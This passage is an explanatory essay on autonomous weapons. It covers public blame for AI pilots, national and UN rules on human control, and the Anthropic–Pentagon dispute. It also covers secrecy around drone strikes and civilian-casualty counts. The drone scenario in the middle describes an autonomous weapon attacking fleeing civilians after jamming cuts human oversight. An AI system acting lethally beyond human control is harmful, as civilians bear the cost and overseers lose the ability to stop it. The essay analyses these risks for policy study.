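Kneer and Christen tested Sparrow's surrender example on the public. They recruited 398 people online and excluded those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or weren't native speakers. That left 307 participants, with 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. They all read about a General Smith who sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. About half of the participants read that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and the rest that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

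Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. Kneer and Christen measured the other differences in standard deviations, that is, relative to the usual spread of answers.

| | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much less morally responsible the AI pilot was than the human pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| How much more morally responsible the general was for sending the AI pilot | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

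The participants rated the AI's moral responsibility above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and at about the middle in Japan, although Sparrow had written that people typically baulk at the idea of a morally responsible machine. The average rating for pilot and general together was similar whether the pilot was a human or an AI, so replacing the human pilot moved responsibility to the general and the machine without reducing the total. Participants still held the general less responsible for the AI's bombing than they held the human pilot for his own.

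The experiment concerned a deliberate war crime, not a mistake, and describing the AI as capable of its own decisions may have encouraged people to blame it. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) is closer to the beekeeper's case because it covers mistakes that killed civilians. In its survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public, people blamed the drone's operator less when the drone was more autonomous.

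This seems to conflict with Elish's account, in which the operator takes the blame for an automated system. But Elish studied real accidents and their press coverage, which may leave out what the operator could control, whereas survey participants are told directly how autonomous the machine was. The public may be willing to excuse the sergeant if it knows how little the sergeant could do.

People's wish to blame someone is not evidence that anyone deserves blame. Kraaijeveld (2019) argues in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* that this wish cannot justify punishing anyone when a robot causes harm and there is no clear candidate for blame. The philosopher John Danaher, whose work Kneer and Christen discuss, warns that manufacturers and users could exploit the wish by directing blame at the machine. If the army told the beekeeper's family that "the drone decided", many people might accept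 that, and fewer would ask why the ministry allowed one wrong attack in 100 or why the scouts stopped watching after two nights.

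## Rules that require human control

A ministry can claim that "the drone decided" only if no person had to decide about that particular target. Rules on human control are meant to prevent this by requiring people to make certain judgments. The rules differ in whom they bind, what they require and whether an outsider could detect a breach.

### The American directive

Directive 3000.09 binds the US armed forces and the officials who buy their weapons. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase doesn't include the word "control". In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva arms talks, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and setting. An officer who concludes that only enemy tanks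 are using a road, and sends a drone to hunt them, may have exercised enough judgment even if nobody approves the attack on each tank.

Three senior officials must review and approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the weapon must complete its attacks within a time that matches the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. The 2023 version of the directive also created a working group to prepare these reviews, which Scharre (2023), a former Pentagon official who helped write the original directive, called the necessary "bureaucratic machinery".

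Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised guns and interceptors that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the separate legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons gives a manufacturer good reason to describe a drone that way, even if the drone might switch to a second truck after losing the first.

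Congress has required the Pentagon to report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and to give notice of changes to the directive. These reports let some lawmakers, but not the public, check whether the reviews took place. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts with AI companies, but the strategy did not change the directive. A contract that OpenAI signed the next month still cited the 2023 version.

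### Ukraine, Russia, China and Israel

Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous operation is stricter, because a person must verify the target. But if the accounts of autonomous tests near Chasiv Yar and in Crimea are accurate, the ban is a policy for routine operations that allows experiments. Only Ukraine's own forces could check compliance, because they hold the orders and any drone recordings.

Russia argues that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. It also wants the Geneva talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Under Russia's position, its commanders have the ordinary duties of distinction and precaution, but no rule specifically requires a person to approve a target.

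China has proposed a very narrow ban. A 2022 Chinese working paper calls an autonomous weapon "unacceptable" if it has five features: it is lethal, no person controls it at any stage, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns to exceed what people expected of it. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to buy. A jammed drone that nobody can recall has one of the features, but the ban wouldn't cover it because an officer chose where to send it.

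Mills (2026) reports in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* that Israel, Russia and the United States opposed a binding treaty.

### Reviewing a weapon before its first use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires Russia, China and Ukraine to check whether new weapons are lawful. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews.

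A review could catch a drone that can't tell tanks from buses before anyone launches it. But the article doesn't require a state to publish the result, or even to disclose that it held a review. Reviews also suit shells better than recognition software, because a company may retrain the software several times within months of the review, while a shell stays the same. Each update could change what the drone mistakes for a tank, so a review is of little use unless the state repeats the relevant tests.

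The UN expert group's September 2026 report describes an autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station fell outside the older wording, but the two do operate together. Sari suggests that states might have to review radars, sensors and analysis programs because they *could* send data to an autonomous weapon. The group's chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

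Under Sari's reading, some targeting software could be subject to a weapons review, but a system like Maven would fall outside the definition as long as a person approves each strike.

### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. The first ban would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects their users can't foresee or limit. Some are unpredictable by design, and others because of where an army uses them. For example, a drone with well-tested limits could be lawful on a desert road but prohibited in a town where it has never flown.

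The second ban covers weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a clause against weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It adds that police forces and armed groups could also acquire these weapons.

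For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would allow attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would rule out objects that become targets only through their use.

These are demanding rules. Infantry are among the most common targets of small drones, so an army facing an assault on its trenches would give up a cheap way to stop it. The ammunition trucks in the earlier examples would also be off limits, even if every truck on the road carried shells. In exchange, an inspector with access to the software could look for a "person" or "commercial truck" profile, which is much easier than deciding afterwards whether an officer's judgment had been "appropriate". An army could still load a forbidden profile after the inspector left.

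### The text of September 2026

By the ICRC's account, the July draft of the expert group's report included the ICRC's first proposed ban, on lethal autonomous weapons whose effects an attacker cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It also called for human judgement and control, realistic testing, and weapons whose operation people can trace and explain. But it left out the ICRC's second proposed ban, on targeting people, and dropped the December 2025 version's restriction of targets to military objectives by nature. When the chair went through the changes in a new draft on 3 September, neither rule was among them.

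The chair also deleted a paragraph to reach consensus. In a transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis for going further.

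Before the adoption on 4 September, the Turkish delegate said that the text's references to human judgement and control set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The delegate also said that they don't rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised beforehand. On that reading, a commander could meet the requirement entirely before launch. Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2, could therefore accept the whole text without changing how its forces may use such a drone. The delegate also opposed using the text as a step towards a treaty.

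Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the text incomplete but sufficient to start negotiating.

### The decision in Geneva

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in November to decide how to proceed on autonomous weapons. They work by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol, a binding addition to the convention, in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiations in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the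 subject.

The conference kept Schialer's two-year timeline but dropped his commitment to a protocol. On 21 November it told the expert group to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, describes an all-night session that ended just before 5 a.m.

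The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both views are defensible. The group has now been told for the first time to draft an instrument, but the states that prevented a treaty mandate in 2026 can block a treaty in 2028 by the same means.

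Supporters can get around the consensus rule because a majority of the parties, at least 65, can call a negotiating conference open to all states (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). JURIST reports that the campaign counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Being open to talks is a weaker commitment than voting to bypass the United States and Russia, so fewer than 65 of those states may vote for a conference. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the convention, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

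### Whether existing law is enough

The case against a treaty starts from existing law, which already forbids attackers to use a weapon that can't be directed at a military target, whether a person or a program aims it. The ICRC itself says the expert group's clause on unpredictable effects puts the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons into practice. If an army ignores that ban now, repeating it in a treaty may not help.

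Opponents also doubt that anyone knows enough to write good rules. The Strategist's *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems* compares autonomous weapons with blinding lasers, which states banned in advance in 1995. The article argues that early evidence of what lasers do to eyes allowed reliable predictions, while the harms and benefits of future autonomous weapons are uncertain. This objection is weaker now that drones with onboard target selection have reportedly reached Zaporizhzhia, but it still has some force because nobody has published error rates for such weapons in combat.

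Most governments in Geneva said that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. For instance, the ICRC and Sari disagree about whether an officer can verify a target that no sensor has yet detected, and existing law does not settle the question. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) also argues that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns and give countries shared standards.

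The case for a treaty is strongest where it would add limits that humanitarian law lacks. The law doesn't generally forbid using autonomous weapons against soldiers, or against objects that are military only because of how they are used. These are the two limits the ICRC is still asking for, partly so that the text "does not merely restate" existing law. A treaty built on the September text alone would settle some arguments about wording but change little on the battlefield.

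Even a strong treaty might not hold in the countries that most want these weapons. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, joined the treaty against anti-personnel mines in calmer years but announced in 2025 that they would leave it. A state that expects an invasion by an army using autonomous drones would face the same temptation to leave a treaty restricting them.

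### Two conditions for meaningful control

Campaigners have asked for "meaningful human control" since 2013, but the phrase doesn't specify what makes control meaningful. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes an answer adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. The paper extends this idea from one person's mind to a whole system of people and machines.

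Their first condition is *tracking*. The system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose an officer would call off an attack on a truck if children climbed into the back. The system tracks that reason if the attack stops when children climb in, whether the software or a pilot detects them. A program that recognises only the truck's outline doesn't track that reason by itself.

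The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person in the design or use of the system who understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. The sergeant who saw a smudge for four seconds was close to the attack but may have understood very little about the software. An engineer far from the front might meet the condition better.

An approval button is therefore neither enough for control nor always necessary. This conclusion is the account's main advantage over the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop", which describe a person's place in the decision process. The account is harder to apply as a legal test, because it sets no threshold for how many reasons a weapon must track. An artillery shell tracks no reasons after it leaves the barrel, yet the gun crew's control is tolerable because the facts seldom change in the half minute before impact.

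An army could measure tracking, at least roughly, by changing one fact at a time in tests, such as adding a red cross to a truck or a crowd beside it, and recording whether the attack stops. Tracing is easier to fake, since an officer can attend a course and receive a signed training certificate without understanding the material.

### Limits that suppliers set

Companies can impose their own limits by contract. In February 2025 Google withdrew a 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon but barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both restrictions.

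Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading models are not reliable enough to power them. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable.

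The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X the same day that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" and was asking only to use the model "for all lawful purposes". On 27 February Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with other defence contractors. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

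Parnell's assurance differs in substance from Amodei's condition, although the two sound alike. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, and the directive permits them after review, so "all lawful purposes" includes a use that Anthropic had excluded. "Human involvement" could also mean only an officer's order to launch. The Pentagon has a fair point that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how an army fights. Anthropic's position is also fair, since a supplier may decline to sell a product for a task it knows the product will fail at.

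OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Its published terms bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". That clause may exclude very little, because the Pentagon's directive calls for human judgment but doesn't require a person to control each attack. OpenAI's other safeguard is to supply its models only through the cloud, which a drone can't reach once it has lost its link.

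Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. The rulings concerned the government's treatment of the company and did not settle what human control requires.

Neither company's limit would have affected the Minab strike, because people approved the target. Enforcement is also doubtful in classified work, since Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played there.

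### A drone that loses its link

Suppose a captain sends a drone to attack one make of commercial truck that the enemy uses to carry ammunition. The captain limits it to ten kilometres of road and 40 minutes, after scouts have reported no civilian traffic. Five minutes after launch, before the drone has found anything, jamming cuts the link.

| Rule | May the drone still attack? | Evidence a checker would need |
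|---|---|---|
| US directive | Yes, if the Pentagon has approved or waived review of the type and the drone keeps to its limits | Approval file and mission settings |
| Ukraine's ban | No, because nobody has verified a target | Times of the link failure and the detection |
| Article 36 | The review does not decide on a single launch | Review file, including tests without a link |
| Red Cross proposal | No, because the trucks are military only by use | Target profile in the software |
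| UN text of September 2026 | Perhaps, if limits set before launch count as control; the text binds no one | Orders and mission settings |
| Tracking and tracing | Only if the drone itself still responds to facts that would make the captain stop | Test results, and the captain's training |
| Anthropic's exclusion | No, if Claude selects the target | Software on the drone, which the company may never see |

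If the captain had ordered an attack on tanks, the Red Cross proposal would allow it, provided the captain could predict and limit the effects. Ukraine's ban would still forbid it. Under the American directive, the test for both tanks and trucks is whether the drone stays within what the commander intended.

Suppose that 20 minutes after the link fails, families fleeing a nearby village drive onto the road in trucks of the same make. With a working link, a pilot could see mattresses on the roofs and stop the attack. The system relied on the pilot to track this reason for stopping, and the jamming has cut the pilot off. The directive requires a weapon to break off or ask for instructions if it can't complete an attack as its commander intended, but the drone's software detects nothing wrong, because the drone is on the right road, within its 40 minutes, and has the right make of truck in view.

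Shorter time limits would help. The captain had narrowed the pool of possible targets by choosing the road and the time, which Sari (2026) treats as a stage of selection. But the scouts' report supported that choice for perhaps ten minutes, so a ten-minute limit would have kept the attack closer to what the captain knew.

The army could also program the drone to land or crash in an empty field when its link fails. An investigator could check that the drone follows this rule by jamming it during a test flight, without seeing secret files. But armies at the front put target selection on board so that drones could keep attacking after jamming, and this rule would remove that ability.

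## What governments and manufacturers disclose and withhold

An outsider checking whether an army followed any of these rules would need its orders, mission settings and test results. The army or its supplier holds nearly all of these records, and both have reasons to shape what the public learns.

Manufacturers tend to overstate autonomy because armies that face jamming want drones that need no pilot. After a scandal the incentive reverses, as it did for STM with the Kargu-2. Governments usually gain more by denying autonomy. A ministry that admits to fully autonomous attacks invites lawsuits and strengthens the case for a treaty. Ukraine would also be admitting that it had broken its own ban. But governments have an incentive to accuse their enemies of such attacks.

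Officials may also overstate the role of software after a mistake. An officer facing an inquiry would probably rather it concluded that the army relied too much on AI than that nobody checked the target.

A statement is more credible when it hurts the person or company making it, as with Fedorov's account of the tests in Crimea and Nvidia's confirmation that its modules were in Russian drones.

### The missing records

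| What armies and companies usually keep secret | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Did the crew break an order, or did the order allow the strike? |
| Software settings | Did a person choose this target, or only a category or an area? |
| Strike logs and video | Did this army attack this place, and what could the operator see? |
| Test results | Could the commander or the ministry have foreseen this kind of mistake? |
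| Error rates in combat | Was the risk to civilians low enough to accept? |

Breaking a rule of engagement may be enough to get an officer disciplined. A warning in a test report could help a family sue the manufacturer, or help a prosecutor show that a commander knew of the danger. Error rates may not exist, because an army can't calculate them without inspecting what its drones hit.

### How outsiders reconstruct a strike

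Investigators without these records start with what the strike left behind. They can identify the weapon from fragments, and serial numbers on its parts may lead them to a manufacturer or reseller. Satellite images show when a building changed, as with the wall between the Minab school and the naval base. Analysts locate a video by matching its skyline, road layout and shop signs to maps and satellite pictures. Shadows help them work out the time of day it was filmed. If a ten-metre lamp post casts a ten-metre shadow, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, which happens at most twice a day in any one place.

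Witnesses can describe what images don't show, such as who was in a house and whether soldiers used it. The Yemeni organisation Mwatana for Human Rights visited several sites of US airstrikes and interviewed 59 people, including survivors, relatives and first responders, for Costs of War's *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026). But witnesses can be wrong about the weapon, and whoever controls the area may influence what they say.

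Leaks are often the only evidence of what commanders knew. Most of the detail about Lavender and the Minab target record comes from anonymous sources, so the public can't judge what those sources left out.

These methods can often establish what hit a building, where and when. They are much less useful for establishing who selected the target.

### A setting that leaves no trace

Suppose a drone is semi-autonomous because a software setting requires a pilot to mark a target before it attacks. If the setting is turned off, the same drone attacks the first truck it recognises. The camera, computer and warhead are the same in both cases, as is the damage to the truck.

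An investigator would need the stored setting to tell the two apart, but the explosion may have destroyed the memory chip. If the chip survives, encryption can make it unreadable. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the Russian drone's code because it was unencrypted. Even readable code may show only that the drone had both modes, unless the drone also recorded which one was active.

Small Wars Journal points out that operators may have no logs or video either if their drones have little or no data link. It also notes that a software update can greatly expand what a weapon does a week after an army buys it. A government could therefore say truthfully that its drones need a pilot's approval to attack, and an update could remove that requirement a month later.

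### Counting the dead in Yemen

US law requires the Pentagon to give Congress a yearly count of the civilians its operations have killed. The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 lists 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, all in three airstrikes in Yemen in April. The Pentagon counted two civilian deaths for 2024, according to Singh and Ali (2026).

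The campaign ran from 15 March to 6 May 2025. Three other organisations counted its victims: Mwatana, the Yemen Data Project and the British monitoring group Airwars, whose findings appear in Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025*.

| Who counted | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 153 | 243 |
| Mwatana | 208 | 341 |
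| Airwars | At least 224 | Not given |
| Yemen Data Project | At least 238 | 467 |

The independent death tolls are 36 to 56 percent higher than the official one, but this doesn't mean that anyone miscounted the victims of the three strikes. The Yemen Data Project lists 339 US strikes in the campaign, and in February 2026 the Pentagon was still assessing 15 other incidents. Those incidents would account for the whole difference if they killed an average of four to six people each. Human Rights Watch (2026) counts 18 open cases because it includes three in Somalia.

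Independent counts can also differ widely from one another. For the earlier US campaign in Yemen, from around the start of 2024 to January 2025, Mwatana counted five civilian deaths and the Yemen Data Project counted 21. The Yemen Data Project's figure covers a joint operation with Britain, which may explain part of the difference.

#### How the Pentagon reaches its number

Assessors first try to match a report of harm to a known US operation. If they find no match, they may recommend dropping the case, so a gap in the strike log can leave victims uncounted. If they find a match, they ask whether US forces "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. The unit assessing a strike must not have been directly involved in it.

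The military reviewed the three Yemen strikes using intelligence, imagery and public sources. It visited no sites and interviewed no witnesses because the area was contested. It decided against voluntary payments in all three cases and gave no reason. For the strike near Saada, the report's table lists 68 dead and 47 injured, which fits the total, but its text reverses the two figures.

A military can use old footage to correct its count of civilian deaths years later, but a drone that transmits no video would leave no footage to review. After civil society groups sent new information about an April 2018 airstrike near El Burr, Somalia, the military re-examined its footage with new methods. It had already acknowledged killing a woman and a child, and after the review it acknowledged killing a teenage boy too.

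The count also depends on who qualifies as a civilian. US strikes on boats that the administration accuses of carrying drugs have killed more than 200 people since September 2025, NDTV reports. The official count of civilian casualties for that region in 2025 is zero. The administration calls the dead "narco-terrorists", so the zero reflects its classification and is not independent evidence of who was on board.

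The 2025 report does not cover the 2026 war with Iran. Responsible Statecraft's *Pentagon says it killed at least 150 Yemeni civilians last year* cites an independent estimate of 1,700 or more civilian deaths in that war. Even American casualties in the war have become harder to track, because the Pentagon now files those from 7 July 2026 onwards in a separate database called "Overseas Operations", according to Harper, who studies government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

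### Israel, Russia, Ukraine and two US allies

Israel, Russia and Ukraine publish no comparable yearly count of the civilians their own forces kill. Israel publishes findings on selected incidents, such as the World Central Kitchen strike, in which most of the victims were foreigners whose governments demanded an explanation.

Gaza's health ministry counts the dead without separating civilians from fighters. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that in May an Israeli military intelligence database listed about 8,900 militants as dead or probably dead. The ministry's count at the time was about 53,000. If both figures were complete, about 83 percent of the dead would have been civilians. But the database included only militants whom analysts could name, and the ministry's count missed bodies under the rubble. The Israeli military disputed the figures.

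Russia's defence ministry routinely describes its targets as military. Since March 2022, people in Russia have risked up to 15 years in prison for spreading what a court considers false information about the army, which discourages witnesses and journalists from contradicting the ministry.

Ukraine documents Russian strikes in detail, partly because it wants trials and compensation. It publishes much less about civilians harmed by its own strikes, and independent investigators can rarely work in the occupied territory where many of those strikes land.

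Airwars' *New analysis reveals extent of US erosion of civilian protection commitments* compares the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. It finds that the Netherlands improved in 2025, for example by setting up ways for the public to report harm, while the United States got worse on almost every measure. Britain ranked last because it has no system for tracking or investigating civilian casualties, and a minister can reject an allegation before publication. Airwars campaigns on this issue, but the British defence ministry cited its findings in a review of its own policies.

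### The American civilian-harm offices

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent, investigate and respond to civilian harm. It placed specialists in the regional commands, where some acted as a "red team" that challenged proposed strikes. It also created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training and research.

In early 2025, Hegseth asked commanders about cutting the civilian-protection programme, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). He offered three options: cut staff by 65 percent, keep only a small office in Washington, or close everything. Nine commanders chose the first, and two asked to keep the full programme. CENTCOM warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification", but the Army's civilian leadership called the programme redundant.

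Hegseth cut the staff further than nearly all of them wanted, from just under 200 to about two dozen by the start of the Iran war. CENTCOM had one person left out of 16, although it had said it needed at least nine. The Intercept (2026) reports that the center of excellence went from 40 people to nine during 2025, and that the Pentagon scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The assistant may process reports faster, but it can't replace records that nobody collected.

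CENTCOM's warning, given a year before the Minab strike, shows that the Pentagon's leaders knew of the risk when they made the cuts. Commanders tend to defend their own staff, though, and the warning does not prove that the cuts caused the strike.

The programme had problems before Hegseth arrived. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that its steering committee did not decide who was responsible for which tasks until December 2024, more than two years after the plan's release. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Progress then stalled or reversed, and by the end of September none of the 11 was complete. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon may no longer be following a policy that federal law requires. The under secretary for policy, Elbridge Colby, did not agree that the Pentagon needed a plan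 to ensure compliance.

Yet in April 2026 Colby had proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its former strength and the level the nine commanders had chosen a year earlier. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that in September the United States sent no delegation to a NATO meeting of a civilian-protection group it had helped found.

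### Freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits

Anyone can request US government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts classified information and anything that another law protects from disclosure. Even so, the New York Times used requests and lawsuits to obtain the 1,300 casualty assessments that Hathaway and Khan studied.

The Pentagon took more than 260 days on average to process complex records requests in the latest yearly figures, and it granted fewer than 17 percent of all requests in full, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Some of the other requests produced partly blacked-out records. The watchdog group American Oversight sued over four unanswered requests for records of two boat strikes in September 2025. Records can also disappear before release, and the group has asked the National Archives to investigate the reported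 deletion of photos and video from another boat strike that October.

In June 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for a new disclosure exemption covering some "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret enough to classify. It argues that releasing this information could expose weaknesses in national defence. Officials already use the label to withhold material about civilian harm, including passages of the inspector general's report. When the Pentagon made a similar request for 2022, it had done so every year since 2015 and Congress had rejected every earlier request, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The privacy organisation EPIC joined a coalition that urged four congressional committees to reject the 2026 request (EPIC, 2026).

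The state secrets privilege is a further obstacle to lawsuits. It lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised it in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a military aircraft crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused because the aircraft had carried secret equipment, and the court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed no technical secrets about the equipment. The same privilege could keep a drone's software settings and test results from the family of someone it killed.

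### The military case for secrecy

Secrecy about tactics can protect soldiers. The Pentagon argued in a 2017 request for an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act that operations depend on adversaries "not having advance knowledge" of tactics or rules of engagement (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Again Seeks FOIA Exemption for Military Tactics*).

This argument is particularly strong for targeting software. An enemy that knew which camouflage defeats a recognition program would use it on every vehicle. Disclosing even the settings that protect civilians could help an enemy. If a drone breaks off an attack whenever it sees a red cross, an army could paint red crosses on its ammunition trucks, and the setting might no longer protect real ambulances.

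The argument for secrecy is weaker for information about past strikes. People in a bombed town already know when and where the bombs fell, and no one can learn how a sensor works from a count of the dead. An army could also publish an overall error rate without saying which conditions cause the errors, or release settings once it has replaced the software.

### What closed committees can see

Some legislatures have committees that examine secret material in private. In October 2026 Malik and colleagues proposed that governments notify such a committee within 72 hours of authorising a cyber weapon for offensive use if it acts without human approval of each attack. The proposal could be adapted to drones.

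The notice would identify the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had assessed proportionality and established who was responsible for the deployment. It would not include the underlying secret evidence. Committee members could question the officials who carried out the review, since a false statement is harder to maintain under questioning than to write. The committee would then publish a censored summary.

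Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. Britain's committee can examine a particular operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over. Australian law bars its committee from examining particular operations, whether past, current or planned. France's committee can't see current operations or the instructions behind them. Germany's oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces, and India's has no legal right to secret briefings. The US intelligence committees can receive notice of covert actions, but not of ordinary military operations.

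Canada's rule is a possible compromise. A minister can block a review of a current operation but has to give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. Malik and colleagues would add compulsory notice at the start of the operation, so that a record exists outside the government while the operation is still secret.

US law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, mainly attempts to kill or capture specific individuals. Sending sixty drones to burn any truck of a certain make probably would not trigger a notice, because nobody has named a person as the target.

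The proposal would need two changes to cover drones. Armies launch too many drones for any committee to handle a notice for every flight, so it would be more practical to require one for each new type of autonomous drone and for each order that lets it select targets in a new area. The law would also need its own definition of autonomy, or an army could avoid the duty to notify by calling its drones semi-autonomous. Malik and colleagues see a similar loophole in their own plan. If the duty began only after officials formally established who was in command, they could avoid it by never doing so, so the paper ties the duty to the authorisation itself.

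Even with these changes, the notice would often arrive too late to prevent harm. The colonel's sixty drones would have finished their attack within a night. But the committee would have a dated record of what the colonel's superiors had authorised before anyone knew about the bakery's truck.

### What silence can and cannot show

A government's refusal to discuss a weapon doesn't show that the weapon exists or works. The Pentagon's decision to hold back the Minab inquiry until after the midterm elections suggests that officials expected it to embarrass them, but doesn't reveal what the inquiry found.

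If a ministry claims that its drones make fewer mistakes than pilots but won't release the tests, withholding belief is justified. The claim is unproven, though it may still be true.

The International Court of Justice considered withheld evidence in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Mines had damaged two British destroyers in Albanian waters, and Britain could not get direct evidence from inside Albania. The court therefore allowed it to rely more heavily on indirect evidence, and concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Britain also refused to hand over its own naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events themselves supported. By the same reasoning, a court could infer from a drone's flight path and wreckage which army had launched it, but that army's refusal to release the software settings would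 not prove that the drone chose its own target.
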